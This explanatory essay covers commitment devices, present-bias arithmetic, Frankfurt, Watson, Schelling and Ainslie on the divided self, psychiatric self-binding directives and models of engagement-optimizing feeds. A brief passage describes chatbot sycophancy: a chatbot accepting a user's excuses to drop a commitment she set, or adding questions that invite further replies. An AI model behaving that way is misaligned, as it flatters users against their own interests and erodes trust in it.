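# AI as a commitment device and AI that exploits compulsion

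## Self-binding, compulsion and engagement

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes now to restrict their later choices or make some of them harder or more expensive. People have long used them to save money, lose weight or stop drinking, and many of the newer ones are phone apps. The same phone usually also has apps that make such commitments harder to keep.

A woman who has slept badly all week wants to be in bed by eleven, so at breakfast she sets a thirty-minute daily limit on a video app. When the half hour runs out at 10:40 that night, a grey screen covers the app, with a button for ignoring the limit, which she taps. Videos then play automatically one after another, each picked by a model trained on the viewing of millions of people. She puts the phone down at half past midnight, annoyed with herself.

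A feed can keep a person watching by predicting what she will do next and acting on the prediction. The same technique could help her keep to a plan she made at breakfast, by predicting when she is likely to lapse and making the lapse harder. In practice, does AI do more to help people act on their considered values or to feed compulsion? Considered values are what people endorse on informed reflection, away from temptation. Compulsion here means a pull to act that persists even though the person, on reflection, doesn't want to act on it. The term doesn't imply a clinical diagnosis, or settle whether a plan made at breakfast has any authority over what the same person wants at midnight, which philosophers dispute.

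### Ulysses, Schelling and Strotz

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to shipwreck. He wants to hear the song and live. On the advice of the sorceress Circe, he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore anything he says until the ship is clear. When he hears the song, he struggles to get free, but the crew hold their course. Because he has no confidence in his resolve, he relies on rope and on enforcers who cannot hear the song.

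A Ulysses contract is a commitment that someone makes while thinking clearly and intends to be binding even if they later object. In psychiatry, for example, a patient with schizophrenia may sign a directive while well, asking doctors to treat them later even if they then refuse.

The modern theory of precommitment comes from two economists who published at almost the same time on different problems. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how a buyer can convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Schelling's answer was that the buyer can make this true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, which he loses, forfeiting $5,000, if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him at least $1,000 worse off than not buying, so he will walk away, and a seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000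 or keep the house. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school and that years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then kept supplying him with examples.

He also saw that the trick fails if the seller can find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. Such a bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the person who holds it is hard to reach or has no reason to release him. The same applies to self-control, where the person who wants the release is also the person who made the arrangement.

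In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56), which opens with Ulysses' order to be bound fast, Strotz imagined someone who draws up the best possible spending plan today and whose circumstances then turn out exactly as expected. This person will generally not follow the plan, because the plan that looks best changes as time passes. A person who never notices this becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. A person who does notice can "precommit", by closing off choices or arranging a penalty for a future self who misbehaves, or can give up on the ideal plan and pick the best one that they will actually carry out.

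Strotz's everyday examples were Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, asking a friend for "a good kick", and his own decision to take a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments although he could have used the interest. Other economists had noticed similar behaviour earlier. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie mentions Alfred Marshall's remark that poor households bought coal and alcohol in small amounts when a stock at home would have cost less. But Ainslie credits Strotz as the first to trace the need for commitment to the way people discount delayed rewards.

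Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, because tastes and opportunities change in ways nobody foresees, and people will also give something up to keep their options open. Software limits have the same drawback, since a limit set on an app at breakfast makes no allowance for a friend in trouble who sends a message through it that evening.

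### Hard and soft commitments

Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in their economics review *Commitment Contracts*, found it harder than they had expected to define a commitment device in one line. The same purchase may or may not count, depending on the buyer's motive, which a record of purchases does not show. A season ticket to the opera is a commitment device if the buyer wants to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she wants to keep her husband away from a football match. Their definition excludes Schelling's house-buyer, who binds himself to influence someone else, and this report uses the term in that narrower sense from here on.

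A hard commitment removes an option or attaches a real penalty. Examples include cutting up one's credit cards and opening a savings account that forfeits interest when the saver misses a monthly deposit. A soft commitment adds only a reminder, a delay or a psychological cost. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a separate savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation", which the saver can empty at will but only while looking at the label. They thought soft commitments were more common in real life than hard ones, and found very little satisfactory theory to explain them.

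The woman's app limit is soft because she can override it with one tap. It would be much harder if her sister chose the passcode and kept it secret, but Schelling's objection would still apply, because the woman could ring her sister and ask for it. Field experiments have measured how such limits affect phone use.

### The arithmetic of putting things off

Present bias is extra weight on immediate rewards and costs. The usual formula, which Laibson (2018) set out in slides for his Ely Lecture, adds one parameter to an ordinary sum of payoffs. Write uₜ for a person's satisfaction on day t. Standing at day t, the person values the present and everything after it at

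Uₜ = uₜ + β(uₜ₊₁ + uₜ₊₂ + uₜ₊₃ + …), with β below 1.

Today counts in full, and β reduces the weight of every later day by the same proportion, whether that day is tomorrow or next year. The full model also contains a conventional discount factor, δ, which makes distant days count for less than near ones. Here δ equals 1, so only β discounts later days.

Suppose a task takes effort worth 6 on the day a person does it and brings a benefit worth 8 the day after, and that β = 0.7. On Monday the person considers doing it on Tuesday. The effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β multiplies both, and the task is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4. Doing nothing is worth 0, so they plan to do the task. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, and β no longer shrinks it. The task is now worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, so they put it off, even though they have learned nothing new. Any β below 0.75 produces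 the same reversal, because 0.75 × 8 = 6.

Ordinary impatience does not make people reverse their plans. On Monday, someone with no present bias who discounts each day of delay by a constant factor of 0.7 values the Tuesday task at 0.7 × (−6) + 0.49 × 8 = −0.28. On Tuesday they value it at −0.4. They never plan to do the task, so they feel no conflict when they don't do it. Strotz proved that people will continue to want to follow their plans as time passes only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate. The economists Ericson and Laibson add that people can favour the present without being inconsistent or wanting commitment. Spending two hours a day on a video app therefore does not prove compulsion, since some people want to spend their time that way.

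In other cases the reward comes first and the cost later. Suppose an evening of videos is worth 6 tonight, and the tiredness it causes is worth −8 tomorrow. Considered a day in advance, the evening is worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4, so the person resolves to go to bed. At twenty to eleven that night, it is worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, so they watch. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), analyse immediate costs and immediate rewards together because the same weakness leads people to put off essays and take treats too soon.

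Present bias can also lead people to do less of a task than they planned without abandoning it. In Laibson's slides, effort e reduces utility by ½e² now and raises it by e later. Someone planning ahead chooses e = 1. When the time comes, the best choice is e = β, so a person with β = 0.7 does 70% of what they intended.

People may or may not foresee this reversal. A naive person does not, and on Monday expects to feel the same way on Tuesday. But on Tuesday, doing the task immediately is worth −0.4 and doing it on Wednesday seems to be worth 1.4, so they postpone it. On Wednesday they face the same choice. The task may never get done, even though every day the person sincerely intends to do it the next day.

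A sophisticated person foresees on Monday that doing the task will feel like −0.4 on Tuesday. Suppose she gives a friend a deposit that she loses immediately if she skips the task, and that losing it would feel like −0.5. On Tuesday, skipping the task is now worse than doing it, so she does it and keeps her deposit. To a naive person, the same deposit looks pointless. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs as evidence that some people are sophisticated, and the smoker who keeps predicting that he will have the willpower tomorrow as evidence of naivety. They suspect most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive.

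Someone who knows she is present-biased but underestimates how much can lose money on a commitment device. Suppose her true β is 0.7 but she believes it is 0.74. She expects the task to feel like −0.08 on Tuesday, so she thinks a penalty of 0.1 will be enough to make her do it. When Tuesday comes, the task feels like −0.4, so she skips it and loses her deposit as well.

When a reward is immediate, knowing that one's self-control is weak can make a person give in sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a sophisticated person may take a treat too early because she knows she will give in before the best moment and so sees less point in waiting. Similarly, a person who is sure she will be watching a feed by midnight might have less reason to hold out at ten. Knowing about the weakness helps most when she also has a way to bind herself in advance.

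### How an engagement-optimized system works

Engagement optimization means choosing content, replies or features to increase measured use, such as clicks, session length or return visits. Designs differ between companies.

1. A model predicts behaviour. For each video that the app could show next, it estimates how likely this user is to tap, how many minutes she will watch, and perhaps whether she will come back tomorrow.
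2. The software combines those estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring video first. Software that selects and ranks in this way is a recommender system. A generative system writes something new at this step.
3. The app measures what she does: what she watched, skipped, replayed or shared, and when she left.
4. Engineers, or an automatic process, use the new records to update the model, so that its next predictions come closer. They also try out changes to the app on part of its audience and keep the ones that raise the chosen measure.

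Suppose a recommendation model predicts that a viewer will watch a cookery clip for nine minutes and a lecture she saved last week for four. If the model ranks videos by predicted viewing time, the clip ranks above the lecture. Autoplay then removes the pause in which she might have decided to stop.

The loop learns from revealed preference, which an observer infers from a person's behaviour, rather than stated preference, which is what the person says they want. In the arithmetic above, the evening's log contains a choice worth +0.4 to the person who made it, but the data include the previous day's verdict of −1.4 only if somebody asked for it. The system can become good at finding moments when the two verdicts differ without anyone at the company intending harm, because a compulsive minute and a contented minute look alike in the log. Use today then raises the desire to use tomorrow, an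 effect called habit formation, which makes the next evening's prediction easier.

However, the four steps would work the same way with a target other than minutes. Engineers could score videos by whether users later say the time was well spent, or by whether they stopped when they had planned to.

A chatbot changes the loop by composing content for one person at one moment, whereas a feed can offer only what somebody has already made. A chatbot can also respond to what the person says. If the woman says aloud that she ought to go to bed, the feed cannot register it. If she types the same words to a companion chatbot (a conversational AI presented as a friend, partner or confidant), it may wish her good night or ask about what upset her at lunch. The conversation also contains her reasons, worries and plans in her own words, which are far richer material for prediction than a record of taps.

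The same channel lets her state her considered values and ask for help in keeping to them, which a feed seldom offers. A chatbot can act as Schelling's third party at any hour, but she can also persuade it to stop enforcing her commitment. Ulysses' crew were reliable because they could not hear him. If a chatbot agrees in the morning to refuse her any conversation after eleven at night, she can still argue for an exception when the time comes. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, makes it more likely to accept her reasons.

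### Whose capability

"More capable AI" can mean different things for that evening, and they do not all push in one direction.

It can mean that the user reasons better. A chatbot might review her last month of late nights with her and show her that she broke the limit on most of them, which moves her from naivety towards sophistication. Her β does not change, so the videos are still worth +0.4 at twenty to eleven, but earlier in the day she can better judge how strong a commitment she needs.

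Better prediction can make a tool that works for the user more effective. A blocker that predicts a lapse at 10:40 pm could lock the app at 10:30, and leave it open on evenings when the user is only answering a friend. This would ease Strotz's worry about uncertainty, since the commitment could bind only when the user needs it.

Or it can mean that a tool working for its provider gets better at holding her attention. The provider's software could use the same prediction to send a notification at half past ten.

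It is often hard to tell from outside whose interests a tool serves. A company that sells a coaching app by monthly subscription benefits when users keep to their plans, and may benefit more if they never feel able to manage without the app. A general-purpose chatbot can explain present bias to a user, agree to a bedtime, and then end its good-night message with a question that invites another reply.

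## Philosophical arguments about which wishes a tool should serve

Suppose the woman with the video app has a blocker that works only for her, and no provider gains from keeping her watching. It still has to follow one of two instructions. At breakfast she told it to stop her after half an hour, and at 10:40 pm she tells it to let her carry on. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Pelc (2026) describes putting the same problem to his graduate students by asking how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust.

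Most people would say they should trust the Ulysses who gave his orders before the singing started. It is harder to say why.

### The case for the planning self

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to move one to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, yet be firmly against taking it. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

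Frankfurt described three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants not to act on his craving. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that he did so against his will, although the craving was his too. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do, but differ in whether the act expresses the self.

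On this account, an app blocker should help the unwilling viewer and leave the willing one alone, even if both watch the same videos for the same two hours. Their viewing records would be identical, so the viewers would have to tell the blocker whether they want help.

The philosopher Gary Watson replied to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, which leaves unexplained why it should outrank the others. A person might care as little about which second-order desire wins as the wanton cares about which of his cravings wins. Frankfurt had recognized that appealing to ever higher orders of desire could go on forever, and had answered that a person can stop this by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson thought this answer arbitrary because it doesn't explain what gives that desire its authority.

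Watson preferred to distinguish valuing from desiring. Appetites and emotions make people want things whether or not they judge those things to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good about doing so. More often, people see some good in what they want but want it more strongly than they value it. This is probably how the woman feels about her videos. She enjoys the cookery clips and thinks they deserve part of her evening, but she doesn't think they are worth watching from 10:40 until half past midnight.

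Watson defines a person's values as the ends and principles they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. He thinks people act unfreely when something other than these values moves them. He also noticed that a desire can affect a person's judgement so that they sincerely think its object worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. If the blocker asks the woman at 10:40 whether she still agrees with her limit, her "no" may therefore be honest but poor evidence of what she values.

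Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, reports a further argument for the planner, from the philosopher Jon Elster. Usually one "self" plans ahead and restricts the other's options, while the other, when in control, thinks only about the current episode. Elster proposed this asymmetry as a basis for choosing the authentic self. It fits the woman fairly well, since at 10:40 she isn't trying to control what she does at breakfast the next day. But engagement-optimized software makes the test less reliable, because a company's engineers have planned ahead for the late-night wish too.

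### Schelling's doubts

Schelling's earlier article, *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), described smokers as behaving like two people, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. The "straight" one is in command most of the time, but the wayward one needs only occasional control to ruin the plan. Those labels clearly favor the straight one, but by the 1982 lecture Schelling was much less sure whose side to take.

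The lecture opens with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what is coming and clearly begs them to stop, yet nobody watching thinks the sailors did wrong. Schelling first took this for an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered what those thanks would prove, since the man giving them is no longer in pain and might take them back if he were told that his other leg was infected too. People who judge such cases while comfortable themselves are in much the same position. Schelling noted that he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed had no say.

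Schelling argued that people ordinarily manage their changing tastes like a fair referee. In summer, they book a winter skiing holiday because they can foresee what they will want. When they are tempted, there is no referee. Their selves take turns in command, and each has strong wishes about what happens during the other's turn. Schelling concluded that he could not weigh an hour of agony against the rest of his own life, just as he could not weigh one person's pleasure against another's pain. People who decide such cases are taking sides. He suggested that it may be a mistake to look for a test of the authentic self, since both selves can be authentic, and that the remaining question is how to be fair to both.

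The same doubt applies to regret. When the woman puts her phone down at half past midnight, annoyed with herself, she has already enjoyed the videos and has only the tiredness to come. Her annoyance is some evidence of what she values, but that timing may bias it.

Still, Schelling's argument seems to me much stronger for Ahab than for autoplay, because Ahab has a reason to refuse that he could defend to anyone. Watson could reply that the woman at 10:40 has a strong desire and no rival view of how to live, and that if she had one, her case would be different.

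### Hasty, borrowed and rigid plans

Frankfurt and Watson defend what a person endorses, which may differ from what they planned earlier. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that people precommit when calm to prevent decisions they would make in the heat of the moment. But people also bind themselves when angry. Someone furious at another wasted night might delete every app at one in the morning, then have to live with that decision after calming down. Schelling feared that if the law enforced such vows, the wrong self might be the first to make one.

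The later self can also be rational. The philosopher Verbeek considers a Ulysses who expects to keep his full powers of reason near the Sirens but foresees that his preferences will change. Under the orthodox theory of rational choice, giving in would be rational because it would satisfy his strongest preference at the time. Elster recommends a commitment device even in this case. Anyone who agrees needs a justification other than the later self's incapacity.

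Elster once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he changed his mind. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the objection that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and noted that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The book's coda still treats escape from temptation as a common reason for individuals to bind themselves, so his doubt doesn't extend to the woman's own limit, though it does apply to an employer who installs a blocker on her phone and calls it her commitment.

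Some plans reflect what a person was taught rather than what they value. Watson describes a person who was raised to avoid divorce in all cases and still recoils from it, even though they no longer see any justification for staying married. The aversion brings guilt and feels like conscience, but on Watson's account it is not one of the person's values. A plan to keep a strict bedtime could have the same origin.

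In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review psychological research in which people partly construct their preferences while choosing or answering questions. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate, although the odds were the same. New users of an app may likewise give a different answer when asked how many hours they want to "win back" than when asked how many they would like to enjoy.

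Planners can also be too strict. In *Personalizing Precommitment*, the legal scholar Fennell warns that people overcorrect for weak self-control with rules they cannot keep, or that make them give up more than they need to. She cites a simulation in which each participant harvested a replenishing resource from a private plot. Those who could see how much remained harvested at close to the best rate, while those who could not took too little. Fennell suggests that overdieting and overwork may follow the same pattern.

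### Ainslie's bargaining interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose work Schelling called the richest approach to the subject he had found, replaced the two selves with many interests, each a set of learned behaviours organised around some reward. In Ainslie's account, no higher self presides over these interests, and each survives as long as it sometimes obtains its reward. The woman's interests in sleep and in novelty can therefore coexist for years, because each prevails at some hour of the day.

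Ainslie held that a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gently. A simple version divides the reward's size by one plus the delay in days. This curve differs from the present-bias formula but produces the same kind of reversal of preference. Suppose someone values an evening of videos at 6 and a rested day, which comes a day later, at 10. A day before the evening, the videos are worth 6/2 = 3 and the rest 10/3 = 3.3, so she plans to sleep. On the night, the videos are worth 6 and the rest 10/2 = 5, so she watches.

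Now suppose she treats tonight as a precedent and expects to make the same choice on the next three evenings. Four evenings of videos are worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5, and four rested days are worth 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.8. She therefore prefers to stop, even though neither reward has changed and nobody has locked the app.

Ainslie called a resolution of this kind a personal rule. He compared it to a truce in a repeated bargaining game, which each party keeps because breaking it would lead the others to break it too. A lapse does harm mainly by lowering the person's confidence that she will keep the rule tomorrow.

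The truce is vulnerable to exceptions. If tonight is her birthday, she can say that watching sets no precedent. The comparison is then 6 against 5 again, so she watches, and the rule still seems intact. She can do the same on any night for which she finds a good enough reason. A person who fears this may come to allow no exceptions at all, and Ainslie thought willpower could itself become compulsive in this way. A dieter, for example, may follow her plan so rigidly that she can no longer bring herself to eat a normal meal.

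If Ainslie is right, a person has no single set of values beneath her impulses for a tool to discover. The values she endorses on reflection are closer to a bargain her competing interests have reached so far. That bargain can still guide a tool, but the tool also changes it. When a lock closes the app, she learns little about whether she would have stopped by herself, so she gains little confidence in the rule. *Ulysses' will* (2012) draws a related distinction, counting the use of external constraints as genuine self-control but not as willpower.

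Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that spending resources to remove or penalize options may be unnecessarily indirect, because a rational agent may be able to simply resolve on a course and follow it. This is a fair challenge to people who restrict their options before trying resolve alone, but it offers less to those who repeatedly break their resolutions. Schelling compared the worry that ready-made self-control weakens character to an old argument against relieving pain in childbirth.

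### Does better reasoning make values more coherent?

Here, a person's values are coherent if they fit together and don't reverse depending on the time of day or how a question is worded. Greater cognitive capability, whether the person's own or an AI system's, might make them coherent, and the arithmetic above gives this some support. If the woman had looked only three evenings ahead, the videos would have scored higher, 11 to 10.8. Looking one evening further was enough to make her stop.

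But reasoning also supplies excuses, so a person who reasons well may find it easier to break a resolution. Benjamin Franklin writes in his *Autobiography* that he had given up eating fish on principle but was tempted by the smell of cod fresh from the frying pan. He hesitated until he remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of the cod, and decided that if they ate one another, he might eat them. He concluded that a reasonable creature can find a reason for anything it has a mind to do.

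The evidence on ability and self-control is mostly correlational. Shamosh and Gray (2008) pooled 24 studies and found that people with higher intelligence scores tended to discount delayed rewards less. The correlation was about −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation between people. Family income or schooling might influence both measures, and choosing between sums of money is very different from deciding when to go to bed.

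Other studies suggest that ability gives little protection against self-serving reasoning. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that people of higher cognitive ability were no less likely to see bias in others but miss it in themselves. Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of numbers, telling some that it came from a skin-cream trial and others that it was data on a gun law. The most numerate people read the skin-cream table most accurately, but they also split most sharply along political lines over the gun-law table. Replications have had mixed results. The experimenters could randomly assign the descriptions but not numeracy, so the experiment can show that politics changes how people read a table, but only that numeracy is correlated with the size of the political split.

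None of these studies measured whether a person's values had become more coherent. The most likely reading is that a more capable AI better serves whichever purpose a person has at the time. At breakfast, the woman might ask a chatbot how to get to bed by eleven. At 10:40 she might ask it whether tonight could count as an exception. A more capable chatbot could answer both questions better. Foresight can also weaken self-control, since O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that people who expect to give in later may give in sooner.

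### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Psychiatrists have had to face these questions with patients who can lawfully be detained. In a self-binding directive, the psychiatric form of the Ulysses contract, someone with bipolar disorder might list the early signs of her mania, such as sleeplessness and reckless spending, and ask to be admitted to hospital and given a particular drug when they appear. Unlike the many advance directives that apply when a patient can no longer express a wish, a self-binding directive overrides a wish the patient is expressing at the time.

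Under a "voluntary commitment contract", a patient would give a psychiatrist authority to have her committed during an episode. Schelling called this proposal, which the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had just analysed, in some ways the epitome of his subject. Dresser showed that such a contract could serve patients well and still conflict with wider constitutional principles, including the right to travel and the ban on involuntary servitude. As Schelling described it, American law enforced promises to other people but gave no standing to a vow made to oneself. Dr Jekyll could ask to be confined, but the institution had to release Mr Hyde on request unless he was dangerous enough for involuntary commitment.

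Dutch law has provided since 2008 for self-binding directives, in which a patient and a clinician set down the signs that should trigger treatment, what the treatment is and how long it may last. A doctor confirms that the patient understands what she is signing, and a judge must still authorize compulsory treatment when it is needed.

Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in a British online survey who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed self-binding directives, and most of the supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking in a recognisable way. The rest were ambivalent or opposed, and their concerns included human rights and whether services could carry out the directives. The respondents had chosen to take part, and many were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mostly reflects the views people hold when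 they are well.

When a patient refuses treatment she requested in her directive, her doctors must decide whether the refusal is a symptom of her illness or a real change of mind. They usually test her capacity, which is the ability to understand and weigh the information relevant to a decision. A patient with capacity can normally withdraw the directive, and if she lacks capacity, her earlier instructions apply. Doctors therefore don't have to decide which self is authentic. However, a person in early mania may pass the test while doing what she wrote the directive to prevent. She may also have learned something since signing it, such as how badly the drug's side effects would affect her. Reviewing the directive after each episode gives her a chance to say so.

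The woman with the video app has full capacity at 10:40 pm by any legal standard. Lack of capacity, the strongest justification for overriding a psychiatric patient, therefore doesn't apply to her, and a tool that binds her has to rely on her consent and on milder means.

### Tests for a binding tool

Informed consent requires that the user know what the tool will do when she objects, what it will record and who profits from it, and that she be free to decline. Tapping a button is not enough. Schelling described a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation if she agreed to sterilization, which shows that a person's agreement may not be free. Frankfurt and Watson could both accept a consent test, though Watson would want the user to decide when calm. Those who hold that both selves are authentic would say consent is not sufficient, because the self who will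 be restricted never gave it.

Review means that someone other than the seller can examine how the commitment is working. Schelling imagined a contract to stay in a cell until one had gone thirty days without smoking. If the prisoner screamed, an inspector would find out why, and if he wanted only cigarettes, the contract would stand. A strict believer in Ulysses' method would object to any such hearing, because Ulysses could rely on his crew only while they couldn't hear him. Ainslie's account suggests holding the review at a time fixed in advance as a compromise, since a person heard in a moment of temptation would mostly offer excuses, such as a birthday.

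Anyone who gives the planner sole authority would also object to an exit, because the tempted self can use it too. Fennell nevertheless argues for commitments with bounded exceptions. She describes an experiment in which Soman and Cheema put part of the weekly pay of labourers in rural India into sealed envelopes. Some of those with a high savings target had the money in one envelope, and others had it split between two. Households with two envelopes often opened one and left the other sealed, while those with a high target and a single envelope saved the least of all. An exit with a twenty-minute wait might work similarly for the woman. She could still use it when a friend was in trouble, but the wait would be tiresome when she only wanted another clip. Andreou's resolute agent would welcome the exit but question why the woman needed the lock.

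Finally, the commitment should leave room for her values to change, most simply by expiring unless she renews it. *Commitment vs Flexibility* (2006) models people who expect both temptation and new information about their tastes, and finds that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. By analogy, a blocker could protect seven hours in bed and leave the rest of the evening open. Elster's asymmetry test, taken alone, would leave no room for her values to change. It favours whichever self does the planning, so it does not distinguish a woman who has come to prefer late films from one who is giving in.

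Kanwal and Tran would insist on room for change, but they also want limits on manipulation, and they want people to endorse on reflection how a system influences them. A user's choice to renew is not enough to show that she does. After a year with a persuasive coach, she may want to keep it partly because it has influenced her, so it would be better to ask her after she has spent a few weeks without it.

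## Formal models of a divided user

Most companies have far more data on what their users do than on what their users say they want. Economists and computer scientists have tried to work out how much harm this can do. They set aside the dispute over which self is authentic and mostly assume that a person's real wishes are those of the self that plans ahead, then calculate how well she fares by that standard.

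### A company that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party host who watches a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Their model puts the company behind an online platform in the host's position. The company cares only about making its users happy but can observe only how much they consume.

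In the model, a user meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two parts of her share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as her actual ones. Four quantities describe her session:

- v is the average value to system 2 of an item it still wants.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time an item takes.
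- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper's word for this is "moreishness".

While system 2 still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After each item, system 2 has had enough with probability 1 − q, so this stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. System 1 may control part of the stretch, but this does no harm as long as both systems want to continue.

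Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and each one costs W. She can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. The chance that she watches at least one unwanted item is p, the chance that she watches at least two is p², and so on, which gives an average of p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Adding the two stretches gives the paper's formulas:

Average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

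Average worth to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It knows what system 1 is like, so the user opens the app only if the second formula is positive.

If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the wanted stretch averages five items with a net gain of 0.5 each, or 2.5 in total. If p = 0.5, she watches one unwanted item on average, so the session lasts 6 items and is worth 1.5. If p = 0.7, she watches 2.3 unwanted items, and the session lasts 7.3 items but is worth 0.17. At p = 0.75 it would last 8 items and be worth −0.5, so she stops coming. The threshold is p ≈ 0.714, where the session lasts 7.5 items and is worth nothing to her.

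Suppose the company tests changes to its feed and keeps those that lengthen sessions. As p rises, sessions get longer until the user quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest on the feed that leaves system 2 with a net gain of zero. They offer this as an explanation for people who use a platform heavily and then delete their accounts.

The argument does not involve advertising. The paper points out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned only from her behaviour. A tool that serves only its user can therefore still feed her compulsion, and changing who owns the software or how it earns money would not be enough to prevent this.

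### When longer sessions are better sessions

The same formulas show why engagement is not always a bad sign. The table starts from the session above with p = 0.5 and changes the content in four ways, keeping W at 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Items | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
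| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 11 | 1.0 |

The two feeds with p = 0.7 have the same average session length, but one eliminates nearly all of the user's gain and the other slightly increases it. A company that sees only session length cannot tell them apart. The feed that stays interesting for longer raises both engagement and welfare because the extra items are ones system 2 wants.

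The padded feed harms the user without increasing p, such as by showing her a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than some less engaging alternative, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer while giving less value per item. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

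A company often cannot change one quantity alone, since a video that grabs system 1 may also please system 2. Suppose each item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 1.5 + p. With q = 0.8, a feed with p = 0 gives sessions of 5 items worth 2.5. Welfare then rises with engagement up to p ≈ 0.55, where a session lasts 6.2 items and is worth 4.0. Raising p further lowers welfare, because the loss from additional unwanted items exceeds the gain in value. If the company kept raising p, sessions would reach 11.9 items and their net value would fall to zero.

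The paper suggests several ways to find out which kind of content a platform has. Surveys are too scarce to rank every video, but they can show whether changes that lengthen sessions also make them more satisfying. The number of visitors is another clue. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.75, the user with W = 1 stops visiting, but someone with little else to do, whose W is 0.5, still gains 3.5 from each visit. The number of visitors falls, while the average session among those who remain gets longer.

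A company can also interrupt people and see who leaves. In the model, a suggested break is an item that has no value, never hooks system 1 and never satisfies system 2. Replacing one item in ten with a break raises the value of a session from 0.17 to 0.24 when p = 0.7, but lowers it from 1.5 to 1.1 when p = 0.5. In the second case, the user was mostly watching things she wanted, so the breaks waste her time. Autoplay works in the opposite direction, by raising p.

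When autoplay is off and people choose the next video, each thumbnail they see could catch system 1. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, a screen of six has a 47% chance. With more thumbnails, system 2 has better options but gets to choose less often. In most of the paper's examples, engagement peaks at a higher number of options than is best for the user, though there is an exception.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarizes a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender can exploit the gap between temptation and welfare by steering users towards engaging but unsatisfying options. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues conclude more generally that algorithms should infer people's mental states as well as predict their behaviour.

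### Retraining the feed

In the models so far, the user can only visit or stay away. In practice she can also try to train the software by scrolling past things she would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes.

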